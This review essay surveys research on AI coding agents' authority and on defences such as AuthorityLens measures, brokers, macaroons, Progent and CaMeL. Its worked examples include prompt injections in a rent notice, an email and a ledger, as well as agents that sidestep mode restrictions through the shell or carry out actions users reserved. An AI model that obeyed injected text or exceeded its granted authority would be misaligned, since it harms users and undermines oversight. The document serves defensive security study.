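The name of an agent's mode can be a poor guide to its authority. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found two examples. In one coding agent, a mode meant for planning allowed exactly the same outcomes as the ordinary mode. In another, "full access" added only two outcomes to the 597 already possible, but the agent no longer needed anyone's approval for any of them.

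### Outcomes and minimal coalitions

Chen and colleagues start from the outcomes an agent system could produce and work back to the principals needed for each. Their outcome portfolio is a fixed list of 599 consequential outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a credentials file. The largest groups concern files and their contents (146 outcomes), the environments in which programs run (107) and software development (99).

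Each entry on the list describes a result, so the researchers can apply the same list to products with different tools. Replacing a credential, for example, counts only if someone activates the new one and retires the old one, and deploying software counts only if the running application changes.

For each outcome, they look for minimal coalitions, which are groups of principals that can bring about the outcome together but not if any member is removed. In the nine-item example, the agent and the phone's owner form a minimal coalition for the bank account, because neither can reset the account's password alone. If a colleague who contributes nothing joins them, the group can still reset the password but is no longer minimal. Someone who has to approve the action during the task counts as a member, but someone who signed in to a service before the task began does not.

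In the products Chen and colleagues examined, the principals are the user, the main agent, any agents it starts and sometimes a second model that reviews requests. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) finds that agents have no principal of their own on the computer. Chen and colleagues can still count the agent and the user separately because they look at who must contribute for an outcome to occur.

### Three measures and a banking example

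Chen and colleagues illustrate their measures with a single outcome, compensation reaching a client's account, at three banks. At bank A, the case handler has no access to payments, so nobody can pay the client. At bank B, the handler can pay directly. At bank C, the handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer can only approve one, so both have to act.

Let n be the number of outcomes in the portfolio and r the number that at least one coalition can bring about. Let m(x) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition for outcome x. Two of the measures describe the whole system:

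share possible = r / n

average participation = (sum of m(x) over the r possible outcomes) / r

The remaining measure gives each principal p a score. Let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition for x that includes p. Then

score of p = (1/n) × (sum of 1/d(p, x) over all n outcomes),

where an outcome adds nothing if p belongs to none of its minimal coalitions. A principal who can act alone gets 1 for that outcome, and one who needs a single partner gets ½. With payment as the only outcome in the portfolio, the banks compare as follows:

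| Bank | Minimal coalition | Share possible | Average participation | Handler's score | Reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | undefined | 0 | no reviewer |
| B | handler | 1 | 1 | 1 | no reviewer |
| C | handler and reviewer | 1 | 2 | ½ | ½ |

Suppose bank C then hires a manager who can pay clients directly. The manager alone is now a minimal coalition, so average participation falls to 1. The handler and the reviewer keep their scores of ½ because they can still make the payment together. A score therefore measures what a principal could contribute, even if others could do the task without that principal.

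Agents can start other agents during a task, so the set of available agents can change. The researchers therefore collect the minimal coalitions from every state that the settings allow, and the smallest of these coalitions determines m(x).

### Results for 13 configurations

Chen and colleagues examined three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anomaly's OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI, in 13 configurations. They read the source code of particular versions and ran controlled experiments, which demonstrated each of the 599 operations at least once. They relied on arguments about how each product works to show that an outcome was impossible or that fewer principals could not produce it.

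| Configuration | One principal enough | Two needed | Three needed | Not possible | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.467 |
| Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.857 |
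| Gemini Default, model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.837 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit, model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo, model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan, model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.947 |

In Codex's Ask mode, the agent needs the user's approval for 279 outcomes. In Auto mode, a reviewing model called Guardian gives the approval instead. The average is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or 1.467. The agent's own score is

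(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 457.5 / 599 = 0.764.

Full Access raises this score to 1, because the agent can bring about all 599 outcomes alone. The two additional outcomes are changing a password and activating membership of a user group. Nearly all the change is therefore in who has to agree, rather than in what Codex can do.

Gemini CLI's ordinary modes all allow the same 552 outcomes but differ in how many require the user to confirm an action. Default mode requires confirmation for 473 outcomes and Yolo mode for seven. Turning on model review leaves every outcome possible but requires another model's approval for all except 11.

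Average participation can mislead unless it is reported with the share of outcomes that are possible. Gemini's Plan mode restrains the agent more than Default does, even though its average is lower (1.092 against 1.857). In Plan mode the agent can bring about 69 outcomes alone, compared with 79 in Default, and can take part in far fewer overall. The average is lower because Plan mode rules out most of the outcomes that would have needed the user.

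### Why a restriction may change nothing

OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the agent's usual file-editing tool, but the agent can still edit files with shell commands or pass work to other agents that have the editing tool. Plan mode therefore allows the same 537 outcomes as Build mode, and in both modes each outcome requires only one principal. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, which cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

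The shell matters so much because it can start almost any other program on the machine, including database tools and programs already signed in to online services. An agent with only a shell may be able to do more than an agent with twenty narrow tools, so the number of tools is a poor measure of an agent's authority.

A restriction makes an outcome impossible only if it closes every route to that outcome. To increase the number of principals needed, the restriction must either close each route that the smallest coalitions can use or make that route require another participant. Chen and colleagues also found that some checks on individual requests in Codex and OpenCode did not cover every route.

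A restriction that leaves authority unchanged may still prevent accidents. An agent in OpenCode's Plan mode may simply stop when it tries to edit a file and gets an error. The measures don't capture how often this happens.

### Copying authority and dividing it

Companies sometimes split work among several agents, hoping that none will have too much power. This works only if the agents need each other to bring about an outcome. When Codex starts assistants, they inherit the main agent's permissions and approval settings. In Ask mode, the main agent and each assistant have a score of 0.764, however many assistants there are. Chen and colleagues call this replication, meaning that more agents hold the same authority but no outcome requires more participants than before.

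An agent can have the same authority as the main agent even when its name suggests a narrower role. OpenCode's Explore agent is for looking through code, but it scores 0.896, the same as the main agent, because it can run the same commands. Gemini's Investigator is closer to what its name suggests, since it can only read, and it scores 0.115 when model review is off.

Requiring another principal divides authority. In Gemini's Yolo mode, turning on model review lowers the agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468 and gives the reviewer a score of 0.450. Copying authority can raise the sum of the scores without lowering any of them, because they don't have to add up to a fixed total.

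A reviewer may also have its own authority. Codex's Guardian can bring about 134 outcomes alone, 104 of which are reads. Counting each of the 279 outcomes it reviews as half, its score is (134 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.457. Guardian therefore shares authority with the main agent over the reviewed outcomes and duplicates the main agent's authority over others.

The way agents are organized can also affect whether they use authority they were told not to use. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions, for example by asking them to prepare payments but not issue them. The agents always had the tools for the reserved actions. Single agents carried out a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks, and networks of equal agents did so in 0.7%. Hierarchies, in which supervising agents passed work down to others, did so in 11.7%. The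 rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three, but the deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, so depth may not be the only cause. No attacker was involved. The user's restriction often got weaker or disappeared as one agent restated the task for the next.

### What the AuthorityLens figures leave out

The results apply to particular versions of the three products and could change with an update. They describe which outcomes are possible, without estimating how likely or harmful each one is. All outcomes have equal weight, so an agent's score rises by the same amount whether it can read a harmless setting or delete a database. A company could assign its own weights, but its results would then not be directly comparable with the published ones.

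The researchers may have missed some routes. A new route could make another outcome possible or reduce the number of principals an outcome needs, so the reported share of possible outcomes is a lower bound, and m(x) is an upper bound on that number for each outcome. A principal's score is neither kind of bound, because a new route could raise it, or lower it by making that principal unnecessary.

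The measures also give every reviewer full weight, even one who approves everything. Chen and colleagues supplied the approvals themselves in each test, and acknowledge that people accept most permission prompts. Codex's average of 1.467 in Ask mode therefore shows how often someone has to approve, which may be quite different from how often anyone would object.

The test environments used synthetic data and credentials, and already had the accounts and connections needed for each outcome. The results therefore show whether an agent could use access that was present, but not how much access is present on a real employee's machine. That machine may lack many of the prepared accounts but contain a forgotten key to something outside the portfolio. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends examining a running agent instead of relying on a diagram of the system, and listing every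 destructive action the agent can take without a new human decision, including actions it can take through other services or by issuing new credentials.

### Effects beyond an approved command

Chen and colleagues count an approval as participation, but the approval may not cover everything that follows from it. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after someone approves an agent's command. The title refers to cases where the approval record names the command correctly but omits some of its effects, even if nobody intended to hide anything.

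In one test, an agent asked for approval to install the packages for Vite, a tool for building websites. The approval record showed that a program would run, but not that the installation would also start another script and write files. In another test, two agents called a documentation tool through MCP. The records showed the use of an MCP tool, but not that the call would contact a server over the network. A small configuration file, available before the approval, would have shown this.

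Zhang and colleagues sorted effects into six types: running a process, changing a file, changing the session's environment, using the network, using a container and using an MCP tool. They compared 111 approval records with what happened and counted the records that missed at least one type of effect. They repeated the count after adding general knowledge of what each command does, and again after adding information from the project's files.

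| Source of records | Records | Approval record alone | With knowledge of the command | With project files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built tests | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Same tests across several agents | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public software projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

The total of 40 out of 111 depends on the mix of tests, so it doesn't show the rate in everyday use. The 40 records without gaps were a control to check that the recording method didn't itself create gaps. The public projects are more realistic, but they had only 11 runs.

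An experienced developer would expect many of the gaps, knowing that installing packages writes files. General knowledge of the command was enough to close 23 of the 40 gaps. The six types are also very broad, so a record can correctly predict a file change without showing whether the file is a temporary one or the company's customer list.

Any automatic rule that uses only the record can still fail when the record omits effects. Suppose two installations have identical records, but one runs a harmless script and the other runs a script that should need separate approval. The rule receives the same input both times, so it can't be guaranteed to give the right answer in both cases. Zhang and colleagues prove that choosing at random doesn't solve this either.

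They then tested whether a program could predict the effects from the project's files before anything ran. They fixed its predictions in advance for 18 workflows in projects they had not used before, and 17 of these ran. Records based on the command alone missed ten effects across the 17 runs, and adding the predictions reduced this to three. But the policy they tried would have requested an additional approval in 17 of the 18 cases, although in nine of the runs the command-only record already covered everything that happened. Users might well stop reading so many unnecessary prompts, as most of the Android users did with permission screens.

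### Unneeded access that defences leave open

Many developers put a defence between an agent and its tools to allow or block its calls. Researchers usually test such defences by trying to mislead the agent and counting how often the attack works. If the agent ignores the attacker, the defence passes the test even though it might have allowed the harmful call. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the defence on calls that the agent never made. Yang and colleagues instead measured whether agents choose more powerful tools than they need.

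In one task, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which requires changing scheduled payment 7 to the new amount. An attacker has added text to the notice instructing the agent to change payment 6 so that the money goes to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a defence that checks only the tool's name has to allow both or neither.

Sharma and colleagues generated 10,471 tests of this kind from 97 tasks. They weighted each unneeded call 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether its effect can be undone and whether it involves other people or money. The "access left open" in the table is the weighted share of unneeded calls that a defence allowed. All five defences used Anthropic's Sonnet 5 model to make decisions.

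| Defence | Access left open | Necessary calls allowed | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | not measured | 92.4% | 89.0% |

For comparison, a list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on how the agent uses them, left 35.5% open. A list that specified the exact details of each call left 0.2% open, but writing it requires knowing the correct solution in advance.

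The top four defences can't be ranked by how much access they leave open, because their margins of error overlap. They differ much more in how many tasks agents complete. Progent and AC4A left similar amounts of access open, but agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent.

The figure for Claude Code's Auto mode is less comparable because the researchers had to instruct the agent to make each call, and the score leaves out calls the agent refused to make. They put these instructions in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. When they put them in the user's message instead, Auto mode allowed every call. The scores also depend on which calls count as unneeded. The benchmark's own checks could confirm only 27% of the labels, and for the rest, Sharma and colleagues relied on the rules they had used to create the tests.

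Packages of instructions and scripts that people add to their agents can also bring excess access. *SkillScope* (2026) used automated analysis to examine 68,312 of these packages and confirmed that 6,590 (9.6%) contained actions with more privilege than the task needed. More than half of those were tools or productivity packages. Installing a package can therefore expand an agent's authority even if the user never changes the agent's mode.

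## Which designs reduce what an agent can reach?

A designer can reduce what an agent can reach by removing items, removing rules that lead from one item to another, or making a rule depend on another principal. In the nine-item example, taking the deploy token out of the repository reduces the number of items the agent can reach from seven to one. Either cutting the pipeline off from the cloud role or having a second person check each release reduces it to three.

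### Credentials that expire with the task

In *The Agent Access Model*, a 2026 proposal from Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that each run of an agent should get its own credential, which expires by the time the task ends so that the agent can't use it afterward. An administrator writes a template for each type of task, such as "read these three tables for ten minutes". When a run starts, the system grants only the permissions in the template that both the person who started the run and the agent service also hold.

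OAuth's token exchange extension lets a program present a broad token and receive one limited to a particular service, resource or scope. The service that issues the tokens decides how narrow the new one is.

Expiry works well against stray credentials. If the token on the PocketOS founder's machine had expired, the agent couldn't have deleted anything with it. But an unexpired token with the same scope would have been just as dangerous, because the deletion took nine seconds.

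### Brokers that keep the key

An agent can still leak a short-lived credential by printing it or repeating it in an answer. To prevent this, a company can keep the credential in a broker, a program outside the agent's sandbox that adds it to the agent's requests. Suppose an agent has to list a client's invoices:

1. The agent sends the request `GET /invoices?client=17` without a key.
2. The sandbox's network passes the request to the broker.
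3. The broker checks that the agent may read invoices, then adds the key.
4. The accounting service accepts the key and returns the invoices.
5. The broker passes the invoices to the agent.

If a broker holds the key and adds it to every request, the agent won't find the key in its files or environment variables, but it can still use the key's authority. For example, it can delete an invoice by sending `DELETE /invoices/204`.

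The same happens in the nine-item example. If the company moves the deploy token to a broker that forwards every request, the agent's closure falls only from seven items to six. If the broker forwards only requests to check whether the last build succeeded, the agent can't control the pipeline, and its closure falls to just the repository.

Even a permissive broker limits how long a break-in lasts. With a broker on a separate machine, the METR intruder could have spent credits only through the compromised machine, and METR could have stopped the spending by disconnecting that machine.

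Bucci, Caballero and colleagues doubt that language models can withstand every clever attempt to extract a secret. Their *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, includes a proposal by its editor, Alan Karp, for an "Agent Policy Enforcer". The enforcer would be a program with no AI in it that holds all the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. In the strictest version, the agent can communicate with other agents and services only through the enforcer.

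### Limits on files and network connections

A broker helps little if the agent's code can read other keys on the machine or connect to the internet directly. A resource boundary, such as a sandbox, restricts everything that runs inside it, including scripts the agent writes. If the sandbox contains only the project folder, the agent can't use the shell to reach the keys in the developer's home directory.

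Silverlock wants two checks, one on tool calls and another on network connections, so that a bug in one doesn't disable both. The network check can usually identify where a connection goes but may not detect what an encrypted request does there. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where a hostile instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message.

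Silverlock's "Trust Ratchet" removes permissions when a task touches sensitive data and never restores them during that task. In the example, an agent collects a report from a payment processor every night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. At the start, the agent can also open support cases with the processor. When the report arrives, the system closes the connections to the processor and its support desk before showing the report to the model. One ledger contains a note with instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do this, but the system blocks it. The agent can't put the history in the summary either, because the summary tool accepts only a status and totals.

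The restriction also blocks legitimate support cases. If the ledgers show a real error by the processor, someone has to start a new task to report it. Silverlock gives no measurements, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network and computing services that the design needs. The proposal also leaves open how one agent can serve several people with different permissions without revealing one person's data to another.

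### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Macaroons are tokens that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued them. With most other tokens, only the issuing service can create a narrower version. A macaroon consists of readable text and a tag. The service computes the initial tag with a keyed hash, a function that turns a key and a text into a short string from which nobody can practically recover the key.

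Suppose a developer has a macaroon for everything in project 7 at a hosting company. She narrows it for her agent, which narrows it again for a helper agent. If K is the hosting company's secret key, the tags are

t₀ = H(K, "project 7")

t₁ = H(t₀, "domains only")

t₂ = H(t₁, "read only until 17:00")

| Holder | Tag received | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | t₀ | anything in project 7 |
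| Main agent | t₁ | list, add and remove domains |
| Helper agent | t₂ | list domains until 17:00 |

When the helper makes a request, the hosting company recomputes the tags from K and the token's text. It accepts the request if the last tag equals t₂ and the request meets every restriction. The helper can add restrictions but can't remove any. If it deletes "read only until 17:00" from the text, it needs t₁ as the tag, which it can't work out from t₂.

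A macaroon might have helped PocketOS's founder, who wanted a token that worked only for domains, but Railway's API would have had to enforce that restriction. He would also have had to keep the original, broader token off the machine, because an agent that found it could use it instead.

Some systems forbid holders of a permission to pass it on. Bucci and colleagues argue that this makes matters worse, because someone who can't give a program a narrower token will give it the full secret or forward its requests, and then the records no longer show who did what.

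### Tokens bound to one client

Anyone who holds a macaroon can normally use it, including a thief. An OAuth extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the client, the program that uses the token. The client signs a short proof with this key for every request, and the service rejects the token without one. In the access graph, the rule "token gives data" becomes "token and key give data". In Silverlock's design, the software around the model holds the key, and the model never receives it.

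The proof covers the type of request and its address, but not the query parameters or the body. If the address is the same for every payment, the proof doesn't fix the recipient or the amount. The software that checks a payment therefore has to send exactly the payment it checked.

DPoP might not have stopped the Salesloft Drift thefts. Drift's servers would have needed both the tokens and the key, so an intruder inside Drift's cloud environment might have taken both. Okta's list of approved addresses didn't depend on a secret that the intruder could copy.

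### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, the software that runs agents and carries out their operations. This runtime separates the tools a model can see from the operations it may perform. An agent may install a package of instructions, write itself a new tool or start another agent, but none of this gives it access to existing files or services. For each operation, the runtime checks that the agent holds a capability for that resource, that the operation is within the current task's limits, that any required approval exists and that the agent's budget covers it. All the checks must succeed, so a person's approval can't make up for a missing capability.

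Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks. The runtime performed 119 effects, none of them unauthorised, and refused nothing it should have allowed. A wrapper that passed tool calls straight through performed 20 unauthorised effects on the same tasks, as did a wrapper that asked for confirmation.

The scripts fixed every step in advance, so these tests measure the runtime's checks, not a model's behavior. Zhang also ran four kinds of longer task three times each with a real model. All 12 runs were safe and successful, which is encouraging, but they covered only one model configuration. The runtime also isn't a sandbox, so if someone permits the agent to run an ordinary program, that program has the authority of the account it runs under.

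### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's tool calls against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule might allow Slack messages to only one recipient. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent knows the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to allow posts only to that name. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.

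The model that revises the rules reads this email too, so the stranger might persuade it to allow forwarding. Progent therefore passes each revision to a solver, which checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones refused, much as Zelkova compares two cloud policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, the revision from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

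Any other revision needs approval. The limit on Slack posts takes effect at once, while permission to forward email has to wait.

Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on *AgentDojo*, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, *ASB*. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to represent a careless user, so the results came from the quality of the model's rules and not from the solver's guarantee. Rules written once from the user's request, and never revised, had already cut the *AgentDojo* rate to 2.5%. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, but the researchers assumed that this person was careful about security.

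*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent checks only tool calls, so an attacker can still influence what the agent tells the user. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say Progent also can't stop attacks that use only the tool calls the task needs.

### CaMeL

*CaMeL* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) reduces a stranger's influence over the agent's tool calls. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy.

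In the rent example from *Ajar*, the plan would be to read the landlord's notice, extract the new rent and change payment 7 to that amount. Text hidden in the notice can't add a step that changes payment 6, because the planning model never reads the notice. The hidden text could still cause the second model to extract the wrong amount, so the policy has to specify whether an amount from that source is acceptable.

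*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the *AgentDojo* benchmark with comparable task performance. Sharma and colleagues found a much larger loss of performance in their tests. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python that is hard to analyse before it runs, which prevents strong guarantees about where data flows.

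### Approvals that no longer apply

When a design requires another principal's approval, the service also has to check that the approval still covers the action when the agent takes it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 published security flaws in three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed, such as when someone had rewritten the approved script.

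One proposal is for the service to check the approval in the same step that makes the change permanent. In one experiment, agents fixed a bug and prepared to publish the code, but someone withdrew the approval before they did. A service that checked only whether the code had changed published all 12 versions, while one that also checked the approval published none. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents published to a test environment, which their instructions named as the fallback and for which they had separate permission. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

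### What the restrictions cost

The extra computing time these designs need matters much less than the tasks they stop agents from completing. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 22 percentage points with CaMeL but did not fall with Progent. Strict rules therefore don't always reduce how many tasks an agent completes, though a design that changes how the agent plans may reduce it a lot.

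Prompts are harder to count. Shi and colleagues report that 6% of Progent's revisions on *AgentDojo* needed approval, but this doesn't show how often a user would face a prompt. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tried a policy for approved commands that would have added a prompt in 17 of 18 cases. Bucci and colleagues describe how frequent prompts can lead a user to click "OK" without thinking, then grant broad permissions to stop the interruptions.

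Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. On *ASB*, 3.9% of attacks succeeded against the model's rules and none succeeded against rules written by hand. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that people make mistakes when they write such policies. Silverlock expects one template for each type of task, however often the task runs, and suggests using records of past runs to find unused permissions. A person has to review each change, because an unused permission may still be needed in a rare emergency. Silverlock doesn't estimate how many hours this would take.

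### Permissions nobody can predict

Least privilege assumes that someone knows in advance what a task needs. Bucci and colleagues object that this is often impossible with an agent, because it works out how to do the task as it goes along. The objection is weak for an agent that compares two ledgers every night, but much stronger for one told to "carry out Alice's to-do list", because the user may not know what is on the list.

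Capability theorists reply that nobody needs to predict these permissions if naming a thing also hands over the right to use it. In Miller and Shapiro's `cat` example, the user names two files and the shell opens only those two. A user who attaches a spreadsheet to a request can likewise give the agent that spreadsheet without the rest of the drive. Bucci and colleagues apply the same idea to someone who may search many databases. Before each search, she should issue herself a token for the one database she means to search and use only that token.

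The to-do list example shows the limits of this reply. Alice can name the user's inbox and Slack account, but she has no rights to them that she could give the agent, so the user still has to agree. The stranger has no rights to the inbox either. But the agent can already read the inbox for its task, and the stranger can give it the right to write to the stranger's own address. With both rights, the agent can send the stranger a copy of the inbox. Granting rights one at a time limits what the agent can open, but something else, such as CaMeL's labels or Silverlock's ratchet, has to control where the contents go.

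Most existing services also can't accept rights handed over this way, because they use the caller's identity to determine what the caller may do. A company can't change how its bank or email provider works, but it can put a broker in front of these services that forwards only requests about things the user has named. Someone then has to write a rule for each service.

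## How do current schemes classify agents by access?

Most schemes classify an AI agent by how much it does without a person, or by the kind of product it is. Of five prominent schemes, only two would reclassify an agent because its machine also held a working production token. Both would do so only if the person applying the scheme knew about the token.

### Models, products and deployments

A label can describe a model, a product or a deployment. A model is the trained language model that generates text. A product is a model plus the software, tools and default settings that a developer supplies to every customer. A deployment is one customer's installation of the product, with its own files, accounts and credentials.

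An agent's closure depends on what it holds and on the rules that apply where it runs, so only a specific deployment has a closure. The same model can power a chatbot that only answers questions or a coding agent with a shell, and that coding agent can run on an empty rented machine or on the laptop of someone who manages the company's bank account.

To compare the schemes, consider an agent modelled on the one that deleted PocketOS's database. A developer asks it to fix a fault in the staging environment. It reads public bug reports, runs shell commands without asking for approval, and contacts her only when it gets stuck. The code is open source and staging contains invented records. In the first version, the machine's only credential is a token for staging. The second version is identical except that an unrelated file contains a second token, which can delete the live customer database.

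### Levels of human involvement

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user. Their levels take their names from the user's role:

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | operator | the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| L2 | collaborator | both plan, delegate and carry out tasks |
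| L3 | consultant | the agent leads and asks for advice and preferences |
| L4 | approver | the agent contacts the user only about obstacles or consequential actions |
| L5 | observer | the user can watch the agent or switch it off |

The test agent is at L4 in both versions because the token doesn't change the developer's role. Feng and colleagues treat access to tools as a separate property, which they call agency. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. That agent could therefore be at L5, one level above an agent that can delete a company's database.

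The token may still affect how often the developer gets involved. One reason an L4 agent contacts its user is to get a password or key she hasn't shared. If it finds a key on the disk, it no longer has to ask her for one.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies can use to sort agents they build themselves, adopts the autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses their distinction between autonomy and skill. It also describes an older scale on which level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". Those names describe the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues' names describe the user's, so a level number means little unless the label also names the scale.

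*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also uses the levels. It records 45 fields of information about each of 30 products, based on public documents, demonstrations and developers' corrections, not experiments. It groups the products into chat applications with agentic tools (12), browser-based agents (5) and enterprise workflow agents (13).

These categories describe how people use a product, and products in the same category can differ greatly in what they reach. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code are both chat applications. ChatGPT Agent works in a hosted virtual computer, with a terminal that has limited network access. Claude Code can use the files and shell on the customer's machine, so a token on a developer's laptop matters much more for it.

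The index does record this difference in other fields. Its entry for Claude Code lists the file system, shell commands and MCP as the ways the agent can act, and gives its autonomy as L1 to L4, depending on the mode. A careful reader could infer that the agent might use a token stored on the disk. But the entry describes every customer's copy, so it is the same for both versions of the test agent.

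AWS's scheme, published in November 2025, has four scopes. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* calls it a way "to classify use cases", so it labels deployments:

| Scope | Who starts the work | What the agent may change |
|---|---|---|
| 1: No agency | a person | nothing |
| 2: Prescribed agency | a person | what a person approves each time |
| 3: Supervised agency | a person | anything within set bounds, without further approval |
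| 4: Full agency | the agent itself | anything within its intended design, with minimal oversight |

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* illustrates its scopes with an agent that arranges meetings. In Scope 1 the agent finds a free time, in Scope 2 it asks for approval before sending the invitations, and in Scope 3 it sends them without asking for approval. In Scope 4 it notices in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the meeting without being asked.

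The test agent belongs in Scope 3 because the developer starts the task but doesn't approve each step. With the production token, it no longer fits that description well, since it can act outside the bounds she intended. It doesn't fit Scope 4 either, because she still has to start it, so it stays in Scope 3.

AWS defines agency as the actions a system is "permitted and enabled" to take, and "enabled" could cover the token. It also says that agency and autonomy can differ, but gives both the same level in every scope: none, limited, high or full. An agent that could change every system in a company but needed approval for each change would seem to belong in Scope 2, alongside one that can only send meeting invitations.

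### Effects on the surroundings

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, come closer to measuring authority. They describe an agent by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is its power to affect its environment. The levels of the other three dimensions are:

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
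|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no goal | null value |
| 1 | restricted | minimal | single speciality |
| 2 | partial | low | task domain mastery |
| 3 | intermediate | intermediate | multiple task domain mastery |
| 4 | high | high | majority task domain mastery |
| 5 | full | unbounded | fully general |

Efficacy combines the agent's impact within an environment with the type of environment:

| Environment | Observation only | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
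|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world through people, while in a physical environment it acts on objects directly.

Staging is closest to a simulated environment. If the test agent can make substantial, lasting changes there, its efficacy is E.2. The production token connects it to a live database, which doesn't exactly fit the other two types, mediated and physical, because no person stands between the agent and the database and the agent doesn't move physical objects. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools can also send requests directly to other services, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still place it mainly in a mediated environment and rate it E.3. By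 that precedent, the token raises the test agent's efficacy from E.2 to E.3.

Its other levels don't change. If we follow the profile of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, they are A.3, GC.4 and G.3.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that one model's profile "may vary hugely" with its environment and tools, so in principle their scheme labels deployments. But their profile of Claude describes the model with a general set of tools, not an installation at a particular company. That profile gives E.3 whether or not a machine holds the token. They also call the efficacy levels rough guides and say that a particular system needs more detailed analysis.

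Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) considers what an agent can do in one session, and defines three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may work without supervision only if it has at most two of these three properties in a session. The rule is meant to limit the damage from prompt injection, in which text from a stranger steers the agent. An agent that reads spam, has access to a private inbox and can send email has all three, so a stranger could get it to forward the inbox. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

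The test agent has A because it reads public bug reports, and C because it can change staging. Staging contains nothing sensitive, so without the production token the agent is [AC] and may work unsupervised. Meta also treats a test environment this way. The token adds B, so an agent that has it needs supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

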